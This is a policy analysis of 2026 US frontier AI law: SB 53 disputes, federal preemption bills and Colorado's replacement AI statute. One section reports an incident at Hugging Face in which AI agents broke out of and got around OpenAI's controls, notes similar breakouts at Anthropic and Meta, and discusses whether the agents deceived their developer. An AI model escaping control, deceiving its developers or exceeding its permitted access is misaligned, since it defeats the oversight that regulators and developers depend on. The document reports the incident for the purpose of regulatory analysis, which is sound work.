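In February 2026, the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made the first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53. It accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the Midas Project argued that this classification called for protections against misalignment, the danger that the model itself would act against its developer's wishes.

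OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said that the framework required those protections only when a model combined strong cyber skills with the ability to act on its own over long periods, and that its tests suggested GPT-5.3-Codex lacked that ability. It conceded that the wording was ambiguous. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation.

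The dispute shows a weakness in requiring companies to write their own rules. OpenAI drafted the sentence, applied it to its own model, and then interpreted it in a way that meant it had complied. A court would not have to accept that interpretation. SB 53 excuses misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, but it does not extend that excuse to the separate duty to follow the framework. So if OpenAI honestly misread its own document, that might reduce the penalty but not excuse the violation. From 2028, Illinois's auditors will have to address such questions every year, which may be more practical than waiting for a lawsuit to settle them.

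### Why the Hugging Face hack did not count

The Hugging Face hack in July was the more serious test. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. According to Constantin, none of these incidents triggered the law, and OpenAI publicly disclosed its own.

The state's answer follows from the text of the law. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face. The damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The strongest case is for the category covering deceptive models, because the agents did get around OpenAI's controls. But the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, that the test wasn't designed to provoke such behavior, and that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A near miss can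 therefore fall outside every category, even though that is when a regulator could most usefully intervene.

A company could have sent the state a report anyway, or mentioned an incident in its summary of internal risks. These documents are confidential, so outsiders do not know whether any did. The public learned from the attorney general's investigation how often OpenAI had lost control of its agents.

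On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Its proposal would extend the law to frontier models still in training or evaluation and require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. Such incidents would include conduct that could bypass another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. Constantin notes that OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, was the first major AI lab to request changes to it.

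The request partly served OpenAI's interests, since the company was under investigation and a new rule would also apply to its competitors. But the rule would fix a real defect. The existing definition of an incident does not exclude unreleased models, since the reporting form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use. The larger obstacle is the requirement that somebody be hurt, which OpenAI's definition would remove for hacks like this one.

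*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance elsewhere, and the definition of an incident is a good example. New York copied all four of California's categories, so a repeat of the hack would probably not count as an incident there either when its law takes effect, and the 72-hour reporting deadline would not apply. New York's new office could close the gap with a rule, whereas California would probably need a new statute. Zhang and colleagues note that the European code does list serious cybersecurity breaches as a category and gives developers five days to report them. However, the code might not cover a model that a company was only testing.

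### Too little or too much

Developers have disagreed about these laws. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic concluded after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they followed the European code or had a safety agreement with the federal government. The final law lets the state accept any federal standard for incident reports that is at least as strict, but not a European one.

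Critics who think the laws do too much argue first that Congress should regulate frontier AI, because a company trains each model once for the whole country. Congress is considering bills to replace these laws. OpenAI's warning about confusion in Massachusetts is a milder version of this complaint. The threshold of 10^26 operations is also crude, since it covers harmless large models and misses dangerous small ones. It may become less useful as developers learn to get more from less computing power. California's legislators conceded that smaller models might eventually pose catastrophic risks, and they told the state's technology department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027.

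The complaint about cost is weaker, because the heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and those companies were already writing most of the documents. But this also weakens the case for the laws, since a rule cannot have changed companies' conduct very much if they were already doing what it requires.

Winshell (2025) argues in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that SB 53 does too little, and reports that legislators gave up safety and liability provisions after technology companies lobbied against them. Wiener himself told Pho that Newsom should have signed the original bill, SB 1047. It is unclear whether SB 1047 would have prevented the Hugging Face hack, since OpenAI could have argued that its precautions were reasonable. But the state could at least have questioned the precautions themselves, whereas under SB 53 it can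 only compare them with what OpenAI had promised.

The fines are also small. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. A developer might rationally pay the fine rather than lose a month's lead over its rivals. Developers are more likely to be deterred by the publicity of a lawsuit by the attorney general, or by the risk that someone else will sue and use a violation of their framework as evidence.

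Some legislators want to make the frameworks stricter. A New York bill by Senator Andrew Gounardes would order the state's AI office to set minimum standards for them by July 2028 (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026). Another bill would add third-party verifiers. Minimum standards would address the problem that Anthropic's change exposed, because a company could still rewrite its framework but could not weaken it below the state's minimum. The office would also have to decide which tests and safeguards are good enough, a decision that California, New York and Illinois have so far left to the companies.

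## The federal campaign to override state AI laws

Illinois legislators hoped states would lead the way to a national standard for frontier AI. The Trump administration and many Republicans in Congress have instead sought a national standard that would replace state rules. Since 2025 they have tried a moratorium, an executive order, a lawsuit, a proposed agency statement and several bills, some with Democratic partners. By early December 2026 none had overridden a state AI law, although Colorado had greatly weakened its own law while the federal government was attacking it.

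### From a moratorium to an executive order

Republicans made the broadest attempt to override state AI laws in the summer of 2025, when they attached a ten-year moratorium on such laws to a large budget bill. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the moratorium would have largely stopped states from enforcing limits on AI and automated decision-making, but would have exempted laws meant to make AI easier to adopt. Colorado could not have enforced its 2024 law on high-stakes decisions, and California would have gained little by passing its chatbot and frontier safety laws that fall. Negotiators tried a five-year version, but in July the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) objects that the moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing".

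President Trump then tried to act without Congress. The executive order he signed on December 11, 2025, required the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the part of federal broadband funding that does not pay for building networks. The order called for federal legislation too, with exceptions for child safety, data center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Those exceptions do not apply to the task force's lawsuits.

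A president cannot cancel state laws, so the order relies on courts agreeing with the task force and on states wanting the money. Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, has argued at every stage of the campaign that the administration has no power to preempt state law.

On March 20, 2026, the White House gave Congress a framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon". States also could not unduly burden lawful uses of AI or penalize developers when others misuse their models. SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's law would all have been at risk. The framework would keep generally applicable child-protection laws, including those on AI-generated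 sexual abuse material. It is less clear whether companion chatbot laws would survive, because they protect children but apply specifically to AI.

### The Great American AI Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, supported the moratorium and then spent months looking for a Democrat to back a bill overriding state laws. He found Lori Trahan of Massachusetts, and in June 2026 they published the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

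*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026) lists the laws the office expected the draft to affect. The draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, meaning that similar duties would become federal law and state attorneys general could help enforce them. It would preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of SB 942, which requires AI companies with more than a million monthly users to watermark the images, audio and video their systems generate. Roll Call notes that the bill itself does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

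The list may be too short. The draft defines development to include choosing training objectives, training or fine-tuning a model, and deciding before release whether it is safe enough. Bullock thinks a court would consider a state law's practical effect as well as its stated subject. He cites *National Meat Association v. Harris*, which concerned California's ban on selling meat from pigs that slaughterhouses had treated inhumanely. A federal statute expressly barred states from adding to its rules for slaughterhouses, and the Supreme Court held that the sales ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". (No such statute was at issue when the Court upheld California's Proposition 12.) A rule about which chatbots a company can offer might likewise function as a command about how to train them.

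Bullock concludes that, on that reading, the draft would almost certainly override Colorado's rewritten AI law and a Texas law that bans, among other things, developing AI intended to produce illegal deepfakes. It might also override chatbot laws such as Idaho's, if companies could realistically comply only by changing how they train a model. The Future of Privacy Forum expects rules on how companies offer chatbots to survive more easily but agrees that the line is hard to draw when a law affects a model's design.

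The override drew opposition from left and right. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, said it would turn the current floor for state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

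### Narrower bills and a possible floor

Obernolte and Trahan returned on July 23 with a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office describes an override limited to three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risks from frontier AI, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and set terms for their own purchases. Colorado's law and California's training-data law would therefore probably survive. SB 53's whistleblower protections might too, because whistleblowing is not one of the three subjects.

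The bill bars "new substantive obligations". Its sponsors evidently meant to displace existing laws as well as future ones, because the summary says the clause is aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. In a dispute with a company, though, a state might argue that the word "new" exempts duties already in force.

In September, Republican Senators John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democratic Senator Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a stronger bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarizes a Reuters report that the bill would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The duty resembles the one in SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024,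 so the Senate bill could override California's law with a requirement similar to one the state rejected. The negotiators had not published a text, so nobody outside the talks could say exactly which state laws it would displace.

In October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The bill would override some state laws and let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anthropic conceded that the override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

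On November 19 Trahan published a summary of an updated FRONTIER Act, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Under the update's "floor preemption," federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. If Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident, as the June draft proposed, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline.

Other comparisons would be harder. The July bill lets developers redact their public reports to protect cybersecurity. A state law requiring fuller publication might help outside researchers find problems, but might also help attackers. Congress would have to say who decides which law is more protective, or leave the question to the courts. A federal floor would also deny companies much of what they want, because stricter rules would still differ from state to state.

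The 2026 election made a broad override less likely because Democrats won the House and will decide which AI bills it considers once they take control in January. The result is weak evidence of voters' views on preemption, since they had many other reasons for their choices. According to Ruddock, the millions of dollars that Leading the Future and its allies spent on the races achieved little.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Where it stood in late 2026 |
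|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Nearly all laws specific to AI, for up to ten years | Removed by the Senate, 99-1 |
| Executive order, December 2025 | None directly; relies on lawsuits and funding conditions | In force |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Laws on AI development, and some on its use | Recommendations to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws "specifically regulating" model development, for three years | Discussion draft, followed by the FRONTIER Act |
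| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | SB 53, the RAISE Act, Illinois's SB 315 and similar laws | Introduced in the House; Trahan is rewriting it |
| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, with the scope undisclosed | Under negotiation, with no public text by mid-September |
| Anthropic's bill, October 2026 | Some state laws | Anthropic promised to rewrite the override |
| Trahan's update, November 2026 | Only laws less protective than the federal one | Summary published; full text to follow |

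### The argument for one national rule

Obernolte and Trahan wrote that "risks created by AI don't stop at state lines" and that companies build the most advanced systems in one state for use in all 50 (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Supporters of preemption usually add that state rules differ, that the differences are expensive, and that the expense slows useful AI or favors large companies. They conclude that Congress should replace the state rules with an adequate national one. If any of these claims is false, the case for an override is much weaker.

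State rules differ but seldom conflict, and the differences mostly make compliance more expensive. Reporting every incident within 72 hours satisfies all three frontier safety laws, and one restrictive chatbot design could satisfy six states' rules for a 16-year-old user.

The size of that cost is much less certain. In October the US Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, complained that Colorado had not provided "any quantitative analysis" of what its new AI rules would cost. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, fairly asked the state to publish such an analysis and use it to set deadlines. Without one, even the businesses objecting to the rules had no official figure to cite two months before the rules were due to take effect.

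To be useful in the preemption debate, an estimate of compliance costs would have to separate the cost of regulation from the cost of differences between state laws. In a hypothetical example, a frontier developer spends $5 million a year complying with SB 53 and only $500,000 each on New York's and Illinois's laws, because most of the documents are the same. One national law identical to California's would save the company only $1 million of its $6 million total. Counting the full $6 million as the cost of the patchwork would exaggerate that cost sixfold. Who funds such a study matters, because a business group has a reason to count the full amount and a state agency defending its rules has a reason to count very little.

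The claim that differing rules favor large companies is plausible because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. An extra $1 million is 0.2% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, but 10% for a startup with $10 million. The frontier safety laws avoid most of this problem by reserving their heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. AB 2013 is a better example of the problem because, as Trahan's office points out, it has no size threshold, so startups and open-source developers must publish training-data summaries just as the largest laboratories do.

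The FRONTIER Act would do little for those startups because it would displace the frontier safety laws, which mainly burden the largest developers, and apparently leave AB 2013 and the chatbot laws in place. The moratorium would have helped small companies more, but only by removing protections that the bill did not replace.

It is hard to show that state laws have slowed useful AI. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and the companies it covers have kept releasing models. They might have released some sooner without the law, but it mostly requires documents they were already writing. A broad duty on everyone who uses AI in hiring or lending could discourage more businesses from using AI, which is why Colorado's law attracted so much opposition.

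### Whether Congress would supply a good substitute

On paper, the federal bills improve on the state laws in several ways. SB 53 lets a developer publish a framework that covers the required topics in little detail. Bullock cites xAI, whose compliant framework he calls "barebones." The June draft would let the Commerce Department set minimum quality standards for these frameworks and license the auditors who check them. Illinois will let developers choose and pay their own auditors without a licensing system, and Bullock warns that auditors will compete to be the least troublesome.

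The federal definition of an incident could also have covered the Hugging Face hack. Under the June draft, a developer would have had to report losing control of a model even if no one was hurt. The draft omitted models that deceive their developers, which SB 53 covers, but the July bill added them. The July bill replaces the $500 million revenue test with one based largely on spending. A company with $100 million in revenue that had spent $2 billion on AI development over three years would count as a large frontier developer under the bill but not under SB 53.

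Federal agencies can also do things that states cannot. The July bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the developer could appeal. The June draft would have raised annual funding for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, from $15 million to $100 million. Bullock argues that serious AI risks may soon demand complex national security work that only the federal government could do, and that building the expertise will take years. He therefore wants Congress to start now, though he thought the June draft would do more harm than good because its override was too broad.

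The administration's actions in June support his case for legislation. It used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from public use. Whether or not the danger justified this, officials used a law written for other purposes, and Anthropic had no established process for contesting the decision.

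The bills have weaknesses too. The June draft would have protected whistleblowers only if they reported a violation of federal law, so it would not have covered someone who reported an experiment that was dangerous but legal under federal law. It was also unclear about what would happen if an auditor found a company's precautions inadequate. Much would depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, has generally been skeptical of AI safety concerns. The July bill would let the department raise the thresholds that determine which companies the bill covers, but the summary does not mention a power to lower them.

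The greatest weakness is that Congress has not passed any of these bills, while states have so far found it much easier to legislate. If Congress overrode state laws and then did nothing for years, the country could be stuck with rules from 2026 for much more capable models. The June draft's three-year limit would have reduced that danger, but Bullock notes it would still have blocked laws that states might pass in 2027, 2028 and 2029.

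Defenders of state laws also argue that states can test ideas before Congress adopts them. Illinois will be the first to require audits of frontier developers' compliance, and Virginia has ordered a study of how to license independent verifiers. If the audits prove useless, Congress can decline to require them. This argument is stronger for rules on employers or schools than for rules on frontier models. New York City's regulation of hiring software mostly affects employers and applicants there, while California's regulation of how a company tests a model affects people in every state, most of whom cannot vote in California.

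### Colorado's rewritten law

Colorado is the best test of these arguments because it passed the first broad state AI law and then became the main target of the federal campaign. Its 2024 act covered "high-risk" AI systems in areas such as hiring, lending, insurance and health care. It required developers and the businesses using their systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when a system unlawfully treats people differently because of characteristics such as race or sex. The businesses using the systems also needed a risk management program and an annual impact assessment.

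When Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado AI Act, he criticized its "complex compliance regime" and urged legislators to simplify it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Legislators later postponed the starting date from February to June 30, 2026. President Trump's executive order singled out the act as "excessive State regulation", according to Marmor, Serafino and Sisto's *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (2026).

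On April 9, 2026, xAI sued to challenge Colorado's AI law, with claims based on free speech, interstate commerce, due process and equal protection (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*). The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department objected that the law pushed companies to adjust their systems by race and sex, and that it exempted discrimination meant to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

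The department's claim was based on equal protection, not preemption. It could hardly argue that a federal AI law overrode Colorado's, because Congress had not passed one. The task force can challenge a law with an unusual feature like Colorado's exemption, but it would need a different legal theory against SB 53, which does not deal with discrimination.

On April 27 a magistrate judge approved a pause in enforcement that both sides had requested. Legislators introduced a replacement, SB 189, four days later. The Senate passed the bill 34-1 and the House passed it 57-6, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Polis signed it on May 14.

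Colorado's new law drops the duty of reasonable care, the risk management programs and the annual assessments. Suppose a Denver company's software ranks a job applicant near the bottom and the company rejects her. The company must have disclosed that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days it must explain the decision and the software's part in it. She can correct factual errors in her data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", ask for a review by a trained person with authority to change the decision. New York City's hiring law gives applicants no such review, but it requires a bias audit, which Colorado's law does not.

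Lawyers disagree about whether the new law covers less. Davis Wright Tremaine calls its scope significantly narrower because it applies only when software materially influences a decision. Marmor and colleagues point out that it covers simpler technology, such as a program that only checks whether an answer falls within an acceptable range. They are looking at different parts of the law, which covers more kinds of software but requires much less of the companies that make and use them.

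Frontier developers gain the most because they have to supply documentation only if they offer a product for these high-stakes decisions. The law also generally excludes developers that do not know a customer is using their technology that way. It probably would not cover a general-purpose chatbot such as xAI's Grok unless xAI marketed it for a purpose like screening job applicants.

xAI's lawsuit and the approaching June deadline probably hastened a retreat that was already under way. Polis had asked for changes two years before the rewrite and had set up a working group to propose them. Davis Wright Tremaine attributes the rewrite partly to industry objections and xAI's suit. The timing is also consistent with federal pressure, since the bill appeared a week after the Justice Department joined the case.

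On July 1, seven weeks after Polis signed the replacement for Colorado's AI law, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted 2-0 to seek comments on a policy statement that used the original law as an example. The statement would treat such a law as "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reported that Colorado had already repealed the provisions the FTC cited. A policy statement only announces how an agency interprets the law, and a court could disagree. EPIC told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law.

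SB 189 takes effect on January 1, 2027, but Colorado may not be able to enforce it for some time. The April court order also covers any replacement law. xAI can ask for an injunction until 28 days after the state adopts its final rules, and the attorney general cannot act on violations that occur before the fifteenth day after the court rules on that request. If the state adopted its rules on January 1, xAI could wait until January 29, and a ruling might take months. Companies that broke the law in the meantime would apparently never face state enforcement. The court had not ruled by mid-November.

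The rules are still in dispute. The attorney general's office promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust, but Crenshaw argued that the promise isn't binding and asked for at least 12 months after the final rules. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked for stronger rules.

Colorado's experience supports part of the case against state regulation. Companies spent two years preparing for duties that never took effect, and they are now preparing for different ones. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the industry also feared the 2024 act would lead technology companies to avoid the state, but the act never applied, so nobody can know whether they would have. However, the state corrected its law without Congress, in less than two weeks once legislators had a bill, and a mistake in a federal statute could last much longer.

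xAI has had less success in California. It sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013, the training-data law, and a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. xAI's appeal was pending when Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* described the case.

### What Congress took from the states

After California, New York and Illinois passed frontier safety laws, the largest developers had to comply with some version of them, which made a single federal law more attractive. The Washington Examiner reported that many in the industry favored preemption to escape a patchwork of state laws. OpenAI has warned of confusion if Massachusetts adds its own rules, and Anthropic's bill combined new federal duties with an override of some state laws.

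The moratorium's failure probably mattered as well, because it showed that the Senate would not remove state laws without replacing them, so supporters of preemption had to offer something in return. Obernolte went from supporting the moratorium to sponsoring audits, incident reports and, in July, emergency powers over AI models.

Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April with unprecedented hacking abilities, also added to the pressure for a federal law. Trahan said it was why she supported the June draft. Anthropic had also supported SB 53, so its interest in federal rules cannot be only a reaction to state laws it disliked. The companies might have sought a national law after Mythos even if California had done nothing, though probably a different one.

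The text of the June draft is better evidence of the states' influence than anyone's stated motives. Bullock finds that some of its transparency provisions come almost word for word from SB 53. The draft also used SB 53's computing threshold, revenue threshold for large developers and deadline for publishing changes to a framework, and its definition of catastrophic risk was nearly the same. Outside audits, which SB 53 lacks, were already in the Illinois bill when the draft came out.

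California's legislators had in turn based SB 53 partly on frameworks that developers were already publishing. Congress would therefore be writing into national law a practice that began as voluntary and that states had then made compulsory. It would also add minimum standards that neither the companies nor California had adopted. If the July version passed, federal law would replace SB 53's main duties with similar ones. The maximum penalty would rise from $1 million per violation to $1 million per violation per day, and California's attorney general could still enforce the duties by opting in to the federal system.
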